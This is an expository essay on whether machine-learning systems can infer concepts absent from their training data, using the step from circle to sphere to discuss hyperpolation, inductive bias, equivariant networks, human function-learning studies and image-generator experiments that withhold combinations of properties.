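# From Circles to Spheres: Testing Whether Machine-Learning Systems Can Reach Concepts Absent from Their Training Data

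## Circles, spheres and what counts as an unseen concept

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and researchers disagree about how far their abilities extend beyond those examples. Circles and spheres make the question more concrete. A circle consists of every point in a plane at a fixed distance from a centre, and a sphere is the same thing in three-dimensional space. Since only the number of dimensions differs, one can ask whether a system that has met circles, but no solid shapes, could arrive at the concept of a sphere. An experiment on this needs careful definitions of what makes a concept "new" and what it means to "arrive at" one.

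### One definition, four parameters

Write x for a point in n-dimensional space, c for the centre and r for the radius. The shape is then the set

$$\{x \in \mathbb{R}^n : d(x,c) = r\}$$

where d is the distance between two points. Under ordinary straight-line distance the condition reads $(x_1-c_1)^2 + \dots + (x_n-c_n)^2 = r^2$. Setting n = 2 gives the circle. Setting n = 3 adds one more squared term and gives the sphere. (With n = 1 only two points remain, one on either side of the centre, and n = 4 gives a hypersphere, which people can calculate with but not picture.)

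A rule like this one, which sorts or generates cases, is a concept, and a quantity that can vary within its definition is a concept parameter. The circle's four parameters are the centre, the radius, the number of dimensions and the way of measuring distance. Changing how distance is measured changes the shape. A taxi on a square street grid cannot drive diagonally, so the distance between two intersections is the number of blocks across plus the number of blocks up. The points at taxi distance r from a centre form a square standing on one corner. If distance is instead the larger of the two coordinate differences, which is the number of moves a king needs on a chessboard, the "circle" is a square with upright sides. In three dimensions, this distance gives a cube.

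Greek geometers got from the circle to the sphere in two ways. Euclid defined the sphere as the figure that a semicircle sweeps out when it turns about its diameter. The commentary on *Definition 14* of Book XI in an online edition of the *Elements* notes that he never proved the points of the surface to be equally far from the centre. Theodosius, a later geometer, adapted Euclid's definition of the circle by inserting "solid" before "figure" and replacing "line" with "surface", according to the pages on *Theodosius's Sphaerica* in Heath's history of Greek mathematics. Much of the theory of circles carried over too, with great circles in place of diameters and small circles in place of chords. Astronomers already worked with spheres, so this is not a clean case of someone reaching an unseen concept. But it shows that equal distance and rotation both lead from the circle to the sphere, so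 a sphere in a system's output would not be enough by itself to tell which rule produced it.

### Training, and tests outside the training distribution

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised learning, a training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights stay fixed and users give the network new inputs. The training distribution is the process that generates the examples, such as a program that draws circles with radii between 1 and 4. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, explains that models do best on inputs that look as if the same process had chosen them. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that this process would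 not have produced, such as a circle of radius 6 or a sphere.

Such tests are of interest because they bear on whether a system understands what it has learned. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a system that has only memorised its examples may handle cases that fall between them but is unlikely to succeed systematically beyond them, whereas a system that has grasped the underlying structure sometimes should.

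Failure is harder to interpret, because the examples may not determine the answer. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) shows this with the sine curve. Between −π and π, a polynomial of degree nine follows the curve so closely that, with a little noise in the data, nobody could tell which of the two had generated the points. At x = π they differ by less than 0.01. At x = 2π, where the sine is back at zero, the polynomial has reached almost 12. The paper generalises this to any finite stretch of training data, on which infinitely many processes agree to any chosen tolerance while disagreeing as much as one likes outside it. A learner that continues the curve correctly must therefore have a preference for periodic functions that does not come from the data alone. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of the many rules that fit its data equally well is usually called inductive bias.

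### Interpolation, extrapolation, hyperpolation

Ord's paper uses geometry to distinguish different ways of going "beyond the data". The convex hull of a set of data points is the region they enclose. It consists of all weighted sums of the points in which the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If negative weights and weights above 1 are also allowed, but the total must still be 1, the sums form the affine hull, which is the whole endless line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space on which the points lie. Estimating a function at a new point inside the convex hull is interpolation. Estimating it outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull is extrapolation. Ord coined the word "hyperpolation" for estimating it outside both, in a direction in which the data never varied.

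Suppose each shape is a point in a plane whose axes are radius and number of dimensions, and the function gives the space the shape encloses (area for a circle, volume for a sphere). Circles of radius 1, 2 and 4 are then at (1, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 2), on one horizontal line, and have areas of about 3.1, 12.6 and 50.3.

| New point (radius, dimensions) | As a weighted sum of the data points | Kind of estimate | True value |
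|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | ½ × (2, 2) + ½ × (4, 2) | interpolation | 28.3 |
| (6, 2) | −1 × (2, 2) + 2 × (4, 2) | extrapolation | 113.1 |
| (2, 3) | none exists | hyperpolation | 33.5 |

Every data point has 2 as its second coordinate, so any weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 also has 2 there and cannot reach the sphere at (2, 3). The formula πr² fits the three known areas and gives the areas of both missing circles, but the three areas alone don't determine the sphere's volume, 33.5. Someone who knows the definition of a sphere can still calculate that volume by cutting the sphere into thin circular slices and adding up their volumes. Whether a learner can find the volume therefore depends on whether it has the definition or only the areas.

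A single added example can change whether a test counts as hyperpolation. Adding one small sphere to the data, at (1, 3), makes the affine hull the entire plane, so the test at (2, 3) becomes plain extrapolation. Ord leaves open whether a few examples just off the line would help a learner much in practice, but the safe assumption for an experimenter is that they might. Leakage is the presence in the training data of the concept under test, or of something that gives it away.

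Much of the machine-learning literature uses an older, two-way division in which everything outside the convex hull counts as extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that new points rarely fall inside the hull when the data have many dimensions. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside only if the data set holds more than roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ points. At d = 100, that is about eleven trillion. They also tested the internal codes, each made up of 512 numbers, that a trained image network computes for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Even when they kept just 30 of the numbers in each code, only about 1 per cent of the test photographs lay within the hull of the training photographs. Because image classifiers still work well, the team concluded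 that lying outside the hull does not predict failure.

Their result is a reason to be careful about the choice of coordinates. A picture of a ball has as many pixel values as a picture of a circle, and none of those values is the number of dimensions of the depicted shape. Hull definitions are relevant to the question of getting from circles to spheres only when the coordinates are concept parameters, as in the table.

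### How new is the sphere?

Grading novelty by how the training data covers each concept parameter helps in designing an experiment. The lowest grade is a new value of a known parameter, such as a circle of radius 6 when the system has only seen circles with radii from 1 to 4.

The next case is the held-out combination, a pairing of values that never occurs in training although each value does. Suppose the training pictures show small circles on the left and on the right, but large circles only on the left, and the test is a large circle on the right. A learner that treats size and position as independent has no difficulty, but one that has stored "large things on the left" as a single pattern struggles.

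The hardest grade is a structurally new concept, which needs a parameter or rule that never varied or never appeared in training. A sphere is structurally new if every training shape was flat, because the dimension n goes from 2 to 3 and no training example showed that n could change.

The sphere's grade depends on what else was in the training data. Suppose the data held squares and cubes as well as circles. Under the chess king's distance, a square is a circle and a cube is a sphere, so the four shapes form a two-by-two grid, with the way of measuring distance on one axis and the number of dimensions on the other. The training data fills every cell except the one for the ordinary sphere. This lowers the sphere's grade from a structurally new concept to a held-out combination, but that helps only a learner that treats square-to-cube and circle-to-sphere as the same change.

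More such pairs weaken the test further. Ord discusses models that take a photograph and generate the next few seconds of film. They learned to add the time dimension from training examples that each paired a still image with its continuation, so a new photograph is another case of a task they were trained on. Similarly, a training set that paired a hundred flat shapes with their solid counterparts would teach a model to go from two dimensions to three, so the experiment would measure a trained skill.

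Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and computers, arrived at a similar division from psychology. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) she distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking, and transformational creativity alters or drops one of the dimensions that define the style. Her example of transformation is benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms, and Kekulé had to change that constraint before he could propose a ring. Held-out combinations resemble combinational creativity, new parameter values resemble exploratory creativity, and Ord himself links hyperpolation to transformational creativity.

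The match is loose. Boden conceded that exploration and transformation have no clear boundary, since any rule change, however trivial, makes new structures possible, and someone has to judge whether the change was superficial. *The transformational creativity hypothesis*, which tried to make her ideas precise enough to test, concluded that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague to support falsifiable claims. Circles are useful here because their parameters can be written down, so anyone with access to the training data can check whether n varied in it.

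Boden also separated ideas that are new to the thinker from ideas that are new in history. The sphere can only be new to the model, which is enough for the experiment. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves full credit for the image unless an adult had been discussing related ideas with her and had mentioned one or two of its ingredients. Anyone who tests a model on the sphere likewise has to rule out that the model had already been exposed to the idea and that the tester's questions supplied it.

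### Recognising, producing, proposing

*Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* (Heninger, 2024) distinguishes Heninger's concern from Ord's. In most of Ord's examples, such as a curve that turns out to be a slice through a pattern of ripples, the extra dimension is given and the task is to fill it in. Heninger, who argues that neural networks only recombine what they have received, is concerned with cases where nobody knows beforehand what the extra dimension should be. One of his examples is a model that is trained to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry and then invents hyperbolic geometry.

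Both versions exist for the circle, depending on how many coordinates the training points have. If they have three, with the third always zero, the experimenter has supplied the extra dimension and the learner has just never seen it used. If they have two, the learner would have to add a third, which changes the form of the description as well as its content. Ord's strict definition covers the three-coordinate version. A broader form of that definition, in which a function of n variables becomes a function of n + 1, covers the two-coordinate version, provided the omitted variable was constant throughout the data. Otherwise, some of what the learner attributed to the known variables may have come from the omitted one.

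The phrase "arrive at the sphere" also conflates three tasks, which differ in how much the tester reveals. In recognition, the tester shows the system solid shapes and asks which of them belong with the circles, so the system doesn't have to come up with the third dimension itself. A system can pass by checking that all points on the surface are equally far from the centre, which is the rule the tester is testing for. But if the only alternatives are cubes, it can also pass by rejecting anything with corners. Adding an egg shape to the alternatives would show which rule the system used.

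In production on request, the tester asks for the three-dimensional counterpart of the circle. The request still names the dimension, but the system now has to supply the shape, and a sphere is not the only defensible reply. A cylinder also extends the circle into a third dimension, by repeating it at every height, and Ord notes that extending a pattern unchanged into the new direction is always an option. A system that replies with a cylinder may therefore have chosen another generalisation rather than failed to generalise.

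Proposing the idea unasked is different because the system, given only circles, would have to discover for itself that the number of dimensions can be varied and that doing so is worthwhile. Ord suggests that this is sometimes reasonable to expect, since someone who has seen only a slice perhaps ought to come up with the larger shape as its explanation when that shape is simpler than the slice. He also says it is difficult because a system that generates new things needs some way to judge their quality, which is much harder to do away from all known examples than between or near them.

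The tester has a similar problem. A system trained only on circles might produce ellipses, the taxi driver's square, or nothing. Like the sphere, the ellipse and the square each relax a part of the circle's definition that was fixed in training, but a tester who has decided in advance to accept only the sphere will mark both as failures.

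## What mathematics says about inferring a sphere from a circle

A tester who accepts only the sphere assumes that circles give a learner more reason to infer a sphere than any other solid shape. Data from a slice do sometimes favour one particular higher-dimensional shape. Ord works through two such cases, and comparing them with the circle shows what extra assumption is needed to infer a sphere.

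### The ripple and the cone

The first case is the curve

$$f(x) = \cos\left(\sqrt{x^2+400}\right)$$

which looks like a wave with its middle stretched out. Suppose scientists have measured it closely along a line and want to predict values off the line, where a second coordinate y also varies. The formula fits, but the 400 in it looks arbitrary. Ord suggests reading the 400 as y², which makes sense if the line lies at y = −20. The expression under the root is then x² + y², its square root is the distance r from the origin, and the formula shrinks to cos r. This describes circular ripples like those around a stone dropped in a pool. The odd curve is what a straight cut through the ripples looks like when it passes 20 units from their centre.

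The second case is the hyperbola f(x) = √(x² + 1). Reading the 1 as y² turns the formula into r = √(x² + y²), which describes a cone whose height at every point equals the horizontal distance from its tip. Similarly, a lamp near a wall casts a patch of light with a hyperbolic edge, and from that edge one can work out the whole cone of light and predict where it would fall on a book held up in the room.

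In both cases the surface has a simpler formula than its slice, with one fewer arbitrary number. Ord thinks this condition is important because if the surface were more complex than the slice, many other surfaces of the same complexity would also fit the data, and a learner would have little hope of finding the right one. He tentatively suggests that when the surface is not simpler than its slice, the most likely answer may always be to repeat the slice unchanged in the new direction.

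He also describes the idea in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every candidate function (the prior), raises or lowers it according to how well the function fits the data, and uses the updated probabilities to predict the value at a new point. The procedure is the same for interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation. In hyperpolation, however, two surfaces that agree everywhere on the slice fit the data equally well, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. If the prior makes the ripple ten times as likely as some rival, it will still be ten times as likely after a million measurements along the line.

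The ripple isn't quite unique either, because a second ripple centred at (0, −40) has the same cross-section at y = −20. The only reason to prefer the first is that its formula is shorter. The 400 could also be read as y rather than y², which gives cos √(x² + y) and a slice at y = 400. Ord prefers y² because x² + y² is a squared distance. This is reasonable, but it treats the new coordinate as the same kind of thing as the old one.

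### Does analytic continuation settle the matter?

Heninger remarked that hyperpolation has a rigorous definition in one setting. Analytic continuation extends a sufficiently smooth function from the real number line to the complex plane, where each number x + iy has a second coordinate, y. The extension is unique because such complex functions must obey the Cauchy–Riemann equations, which determine the rate of change in the y direction from the rate in the x direction. Heninger considered the ripple and the cone examples of analytic continuation.

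Analytic continuation gives a single answer in each case, but it differs from Ord's, as one can check by putting x + iy into the formulas in place of x. At x = 0, half a unit off the line, the hyperbola's continuation is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87, while the cone's height is 0.5 or 1.5, depending on the side. At x = 0, 25 units off the line, the wave's continuation has grown to about 1.6 million, while the ripple never rises above 1.

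Heninger's other comment holds up better. A partial differential equation relates a function's rates of change in different directions, so it can also be used to extend data beyond a slice, but the result depends on which equation one picks. In the hyperbola example, if the surface must have a slope of exactly 1 in its steepest direction everywhere, the result is a cone with its tip on one side of the slice or the other. If the surface must have no slope in the y direction, the result is the same hyperbola repeated at every value of y. Each equation specifies how the new direction relates to the old one, and the learner cannot determine which equation is right from measurements along the line.

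### Four solids with the same circle

Neither Ord nor Heninger works through the circle itself. The calculation that follows is new rather than theirs, and it needs only school algebra.

Suppose the learner gets the value of x² + y² − 1 at every point in the plane z = 0, which is more information than the circle alone. The value is negative inside the unit circle, zero on it and positive outside. The learner must then assign a value to every point above and below the plane, and the points where the value is zero form the surface of a solid. Each of the four formulas below becomes x² + y² − 1 when z = 0, so all of them fit the data perfectly.

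| Surface | Formula | Value at (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Value at (1, 0, 0.1) | Value at (0, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | x² + y² + z² − 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Cylinder | x² + y² − 1 | −0.64 | 0 | −1 |
| Cone | x² + y² − (1 − z)² | 0.32 | 0.19 | −4 |
| Bowl | x² + y² + 0.8z − 1 | 0 | 0.08 | −1.8 |

The point (0.6, 0, 0.8) lies on the sphere, inside the cylinder and outside the cone. Infinitely many other surfaces are also candidates, because adding z times any function to x² + y² − 1 doesn't change its values in the plane z = 0.

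Ord's condition doesn't pick out the sphere. The sphere's formula has one more term than the circle's, so nothing gets simpler, while the cylinder's formula is the same as the circle's. His method of absorbing constants favours the cone. Writing the circle as x² + y² = 1 and treating the 1 as z² gives x² + y² = z², which has no arbitrary constants left. This is the cone from the table with heights measured from its tip, and the circle is its slice at height 1. A learner that may choose the height of the slice and selects the shortest formula should therefore answer "cone".

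Another measure of simplicity, the number of parameters, does favour the sphere. Specifying a sphere in space takes four numbers, three for the centre and one for the radius. A circle takes six, because the tilt of its plane requires two more, and an infinite cylinder takes five. But this count assumes that shapes can turn freely in all three dimensions, so it already treats the third axis like the first two.

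That assumption is enough to derive the sphere. If swapping any two coordinates leaves the value unchanged, then the value at (0.6, 0, 0.8) must equal the value at (0.6, 0.8, 0), which lies in the plane and has the known value 0.36 + 0.64 − 1 = 0. The cylinder and the cone fail this test, but some other surfaces pass it, such as the dented sphere x² + y² + z² − 1 + xyz = 0. Rotational symmetry rules these out. The learner can see that rotating the circle about its centre within the plane changes nothing. If rotations out of the plane also change nothing, then every point at distance r from the centre has the value r² − 1, because it can be rotated into the plane, where points at that distance have that value. This is the formula for the sphere.

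A learner without this assumption could use data from outside the plane. Knowing that (0.6, 0, 0.8) is on the surface rules out the cylinder and the cone, but not the bowl. Adding (0, 0, −1) rules out the bowl too. The sphere is then the only remaining surface with a formula of the type x² + y² − 1 + az + bz², although more complicated formulas also fit the data.

The sphere is easier to tell from the cylinder when the extra points lie farther from the plane. The two differ by z², which is 0.64 at height 0.8 but only 0.01 at height 0.1, where a little noise would hide it. The cone leaves the plane at a slant, so it is much easier to exclude with points close to the plane. Ord leaves open whether a few examples just off the slice would help. For the circle, they would help in part, because a learner could quickly infer from them that the walls are vertical where they cross the plane, but not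 whether the walls curve inwards further up.

### What an ordinary network does with an input that never varies

In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. With three coordinates as inputs, the sum is

$$s = w_x x + w_y y + w_z z + b$$

Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much the error L would change if that weight changed slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient for the third weight is

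$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_z} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\, z$$

If z is 0 in every training example, this product is always 0, so the weight on z keeps its random starting value however long training runs.

The solid's shape above the plane then depends on the network's random initial weights. At height z, each unit behaves as if its bias had changed by w_z z. Since every unit has its own random w_z, these changes distort the solid's cross-section in a way that has nothing to do with circles. Two networks that agree perfectly in the plane may therefore produce quite different solids.

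Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The gradient counteracts this shrinking for the weights on x and y, but not for the weight on z. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies the weight on z by 0.9999, so after 100,000 steps it is about a twenty-thousandth of its original size. Because z then has almost no effect on the output, the network repeats the circle at every height and produces the cylinder.

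Moving the training plane to another height, say z = 5, makes little difference. The gradient for w_z is then always five times the gradient for the bias, so the weight changes but acts only as a second bias. The data do not determine how much of the combined effect comes from each.

Experiments on a simpler problem support this. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on linear functions and varied which directions the training data covered. The networks used the ReLU activation, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the data covered all directions, the networks predicted well far outside the training range. When one input had the same value in every example, the errors were much larger. The team also proved that a very wide two-layer network can learn a linear function exactly from one positive and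 one negative example along each axis. In three dimensions that makes six points, and data from the plane z = 0 cannot include the two on the z axis.

Their other main theorem shows that along any straight line out from the origin, a ReLU network's predictions soon become linear. In the experiments, straight lines fitted the predictions almost perfectly right outside the training range. Since x² + y² − 1 is quadratic, a ReLU network has trouble even with larger circles in the plane it was trained on. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose activation squares its input does extrapolate quadratic functions, but a four-layer one does not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. Even a network of squaring units that gets circles of every size right could still fail on the sphere, because its weights on z could be random or vanishing.

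The proof about linear predictions covers only very wide two-layer networks under idealised training. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) extended it to fully connected networks of any depth in the same idealised setting. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against applying the result to the smoother activations common in practice. The GELU network it measured diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side and grows linearly on the other. The zero-gradient argument doesn't depend on these conditions and holds for any activation and width, as long as the first layer gives z its own weight.

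### Using one function for every coordinate

A network can avoid the problem if z has no weight of its own. Suppose the network applies the same learned function φ to each coordinate, adds up the results, and passes the total through a second learned function ψ:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \psi\big(\varphi(x_1) + \dots + \varphi(x_n)\big)$$

The circle's rule has this form, with φ(t) = t² and ψ(s) = s − 1. A network trained on pairs of coordinates can also take three or thirty, because it applies the same φ to each one. With three, it produces the sphere. Every coordinate of a point on the unit sphere lies between −1 and 1, a range already covered by training in the plane, so φ only has to interpolate even though the network as a whole is hyperpolating.

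The extension to higher dimensions is correct only if φ(0) = 0. Suppose training produces φ(t) = t² + 0.1 and ψ(s) = s − 1.2. In two dimensions the constants combine to give x² + y² − 1 = 0, which is exactly the right circle, so the two-dimensional data cannot distinguish this network from the correct one. In three dimensions they give x² + y² + z² − 0.9 = 0, a sphere with a radius of about 0.95 instead of 1, and its slice at z = 0 no longer matches the training data. In thirteen or more dimensions the equation has no solutions.

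Levin and Díaz (2023), in *Any-dimensional equivariant neural networks*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They built networks that respect a chosen symmetry, such as rotation or reordering, and can be extended from one input size to others. Without further constraints, some of these networks were very accurate at the input size used in training but had errors up to ten billion times larger at other sizes. They fixed this by imposing a compatibility condition, which requires that padding an input with zeros and then applying the larger network give the same result as applying the smaller network and then padding its output. For an activation that acts on each number separately, this holds only if it maps 0 to 0, so the sigmoid, a common activation that maps 0 to 0.5, does not meet the condition.

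One of Levin and Díaz's experiments comes close to the step from circle to sphere. They trained a compatible network to learn a function of two vectors that depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so its definition is the same in any number of dimensions. After training on 3,000 examples in three dimensions, they extended the network to five, where its mean squared error was 0.02. That falls between the errors of two earlier networks that other groups had trained directly in five dimensions, which were 0.009 and 0.04.

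But the designers had specified the symmetry in every dimension and how the smaller spaces fit into the larger ones, so the data only had to determine the rest. Levin and Díaz list learning the relation between dimensions from data as future work. The condition doesn't guarantee success either. When the task was to find a matrix's leading singular vector, the direction that the matrix stretches most, errors still rose substantially at larger sizes.

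*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) later showed how much depends on the assumed relation by comparing networks that add the values of φ, average them or take the largest. Adding suits problems in which padding an object with zeros leaves it essentially the same, provided again that φ(0) = 0, while averaging suits problems in which copying every entry does. Averaging is the wrong choice for the circle. On the unit circle, the two squared coordinates average ½, so a network that learned this rule would accept points in three dimensions whose squared coordinates add up to 1.5. These points form a sphere of radius about 1.22, and the original circle isn't on it. Zero-padding is the right relation here because a plane lies in space as the points with z = 0, but that can't be determined from a list of coordinates alone.

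The choice also mattered in their experiments. In one task, each input was a set of points from a randomly placed circle, and the network had to find the largest distance from the origin. Networks that took the largest value performed best on bigger sets. Averaging worked best when the target was a statistical quantity that depends on the distribution behind the sample. In both tasks, "size" means the number of points in a set, and the number of coordinates per point stayed fixed. Most of the recent work also uses size in this sense, so it supports the general idea more than it tests the step from two spatial dimensions to three.

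The theory has the same gap. According to *Invariant Kernels* (2025), there was no known proven bound on a model's error in dimensions outside its training data. Levin and colleagues derived one for suitable networks, but it tightens as the training inputs get larger and guarantees little when they have only two coordinates. In *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling* (2026), Levin and Chandrasekaran write that a model trained on small inputs can do well on large ones only if the large inputs resemble the small ones in some sense, and that the appropriate sense depends on the application. They compare objects of different sizes through small random samples. One way of sampling treats copied entries as irrelevant, while others treat added zeros as irrelevant.

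*Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality* (Yao, Levin and Díaz, 2026) adds that one also has to choose how to measure closeness. One of its examples is the average of the squared coordinates, which is the circle's rule with an average in place of the sum. If a list of n numbers is all 0 except for one entry equal to √n, the average size of its entries falls towards 0 as n grows. By that measure the list approaches a list of zeros, yet its average square is always 1. A learner that measures similarity by average size would treat the two lists as nearly the same and get the rule wrong.

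### People can do it, with help from familiar rules

Psychologists tested people on a related problem well before Ord named it. Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, recruited 33 participants and excluded one who made no attempt to learn. On each trial a participant saw two horizontal bars of different lengths, x and y, with no numbers on the screen, and predicted the result by setting the length of a third bar. The 40 training examples came with feedback, and all lay on a single line in the plane of possible (x, y) pairs. The test then included 36 points spread evenly over the whole plane, without feedback.

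There were five functions, each in its original form and in a version rotated 90 degrees about the middle of the plane. For example, the rotation changes |x − y| to |x + y − 1|. The surface keeps its shape, so anyone who judges new points only by their distance from known ones should find both versions equally hard. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Function | Error, original | Error, turned | p-value of the difference |
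|---|---|---|---|
| x alone | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.51 |
| Average of x and y | 0.071 | 0.151 | 0.0009 |
| Product of x and y | 0.092 | 0.140 | 0.042 |
| Difference, ignoring the sign | 0.123 | 0.247 | 0.0015 |
| Larger of x and y | 0.046 | 0.130 | 0.0077 |

For all five original functions, the true function best described most participants' answers. Many could put the rule into words, and one called the product "fraction multiplication". Participants were more often confused by the turned versions. Lucas and colleagues conclude that people compare the data with a stock of simple rules, few of which concern how much of a bar is left empty, which is what 1 − y measures.

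This fits the Bayesian account. The team built a model that starts with high probabilities for linear functions and low ones for other types. It reproduced most of the answers, including many of the wrong ones for the turned functions. Its main failure was the turned difference, where its predictions were more extreme than people's. The model is weaker evidence about which rules people start with, because the researchers built in the three nonlinear rules from their own experiment.

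The experiment is also easier than the circle problem in one respect. The training line ran at an angle to both axes, so both bars changed length during training, and participants could see that each might matter. In the circle problem, all the training points lie in the plane z = 0, so the third coordinate never changes. The results show that people can fill in a plane from a line when they already know a suitable rule, but not that they would guess the effect of something they had never seen vary.

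### Are spatial dimensions a special case?

One can object that the ripple, the cone and the sphere all work only because directions in space are interchangeable, which most quantities aren't. If the third axis stood for temperature, there would be no reason to add its square to x² + y², and the sum would depend on the units, so a sphere in degrees Celsius would become an ellipsoid in degrees Fahrenheit. There are also endlessly many quantities one could add to a description of a circle, and no property of the circle determines which one to choose.

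The first half of the objection is right about the sphere, since the calculation above needed this assumption, but it goes too far as a claim about hyperpolation in general. Participants in the bar experiment did best on the function that depends on x alone, in which the two bars play quite different roles. Ord also notes that data along a diagonal line could reveal a function such as xy, because a diagonal crosses the structure in both directions. A learner needs some link between the new direction and the old ones, and interchangeability is only the most convenient link.

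Training data can sometimes supply that link. On a line, the two points at distance 1 from the origin satisfy x² = 1, and in a plane, the points at that distance satisfy x² + y² = 1. A learner trained on both cases, labelled with their number of dimensions, could infer that each new axis adds a square and extend the pattern to the sphere. The test would then measure extrapolation rather than hyperpolation. A stricter test would have to leave pairs of points, as well as solids, out of the training data.

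The second half of the objection is harder to answer. If the new axis is spatial, it doesn't matter which one it is, because all spatial axes are alike. But a network that shares φ between coordinates still needs someone to supply a third number, and nothing in its training on pairs would lead it to add one itself. Ord's arbitrary constants can suggest a missing dimension, but for the circle they led to the cone. And if the missing dimension is time, the sphere may well be the wrong answer, because a circle that stays the same traces out a cylinder, and one that shrinks to a point at a steady speed traces out a cone.

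## Image experiments that withhold combinations and shapes

The learners above received points as lists of coordinates, but most of the experiments below use pictures, which makes it harder to know what a model has already seen. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) report in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* that Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, could draw lizards and goldfish in new colours, but when asked for an unusually coloured panda, it changed the background or the lighting instead. They suspect that the model had never seen pandas in different colours, but this is a guess, because nobody has an inventory of every animal and colour in a training set of that size.

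In a synthetic image set, a program draws every picture from a short list of settings, such as shape, colour and size. The experimenter can exclude a setting, or a pairing of settings, and know, rather than guess, that no training picture contains it. Scoring is also easier, because a small classifier can identify the settings in a generated picture. This control works only if the model starts from random weights, because any earlier training may have included what was excluded.

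The experiments below date from 2018 to 2024. They tested networks that are small or old by 2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence about current image generators, but their designs are still useful.

### Three objects in training, two to five in the output

Zhao, Ren and colleagues trained two kinds of image generator for *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018). The first, a generative adversarial network, pairs a network that makes pictures with another that is trained to distinguish them from the training pictures. The second, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress pictures into short codes and rebuild them, and can then make new pictures from random codes. In the first experiments, all the training pictures had the same value for one property.

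One such property was the number of objects. When every training picture showed exactly three objects, both kinds of generator typically produced between two and five. When every training picture showed six coloured dots, the generated pictures had between four and nine. The counts centred on the training number but skewed slightly high.

Under Ord's definitions this looks like hyperpolation, because the number of objects never varied in training, but imprecise generation could also explain it. Nobody asked the generators for a fourth object, and other properties spread in a similar way. When every training picture showed a disc that was 50 per cent red, the proportion of red in the generated discs followed a bell curve around 50 per cent. The positions of the objects did vary in training, so a generator that fills in a scene without tracking how many objects it contains will sometimes add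 or omit one, even if it has no concept of number. Similarly, a network that draws circles imprecisely will get some radii wrong, but imprecision can't add a third dimension to a flat drawing.

The team then trained a generator on two values of one property. When the training discs were either 30 or 40 per cent red, it most often drew discs that were about 35 per cent red, a value absent from the training data. When they were either 30 or 90 per cent red, the distribution of its drawings had two separate peaks, as if it had learned each value on its own, so it interpolated only between values that were close together.

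The most relevant experiments withheld combinations. The discs could have five sizes, nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and five proportions of red, giving 2,025 combinations. The researchers picked between 10 and 400 at random for training. With 10 or 20, the generators reproduced those combinations almost exactly and added hardly any others. With about 100, or 5 per cent of the total, they produced a substantial number of new ones. Pictures of three handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations, gave the same pattern. The result depended on how many different combinations the training pictures covered. Halving or doubling the number of pictures made no difference, and neither did enlarging the network from 3 million weights to 24 million.

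New combinations are not always desirable, however. Zhao and colleagues point out that some objects come only in certain colours, and the training data don't show whether a missing combination is an accident or a rule. In one test they used scenes with two objects, nine possible pairs of shapes and nine possible pairs of colours. They allowed one pair of shapes, a cone with a cylinder, in only two of the nine colour pairs. The generator drew it in all nine about equally often. With four pairs of shapes and four of colours, it mostly kept to the restriction. The result with nine pairs is a success if the goal is new combinations, but an error if the restriction was part of the concept.

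### Why an unseen combination appears late and suddenly

Okawa and colleagues built an image generator whose output they could specify, which Zhao and colleagues could not do with theirs. It was a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and generates a new one by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Each training picture came with a tuple, a list of three binary digits that gave the shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The tuple served as a caption. A written caption would have needed a language model to process it, and that model might have mixed up the three properties before the image network received them.

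The training set covered four of the eight possible combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The distance between two combinations is the number of properties in which they differ. Three unseen combinations were at distance one from the nearest training combination, and the small blue triangle was at distance two. The paper prints the small training circles as blue in one place, but that would contradict the distances it reports.

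The model learned the combinations in order, starting with those closest to the training data. By the fourth epoch (one epoch is a full pass through the training data) it could draw rough shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth it drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour. Around the twentieth it began to use blue correctly for combinations one step away. It learned to draw the small blue triangle last, and suddenly, at about the fortieth. When the team added background colour as a fourth property, the model again learned combinations one, two and three steps away in that order.

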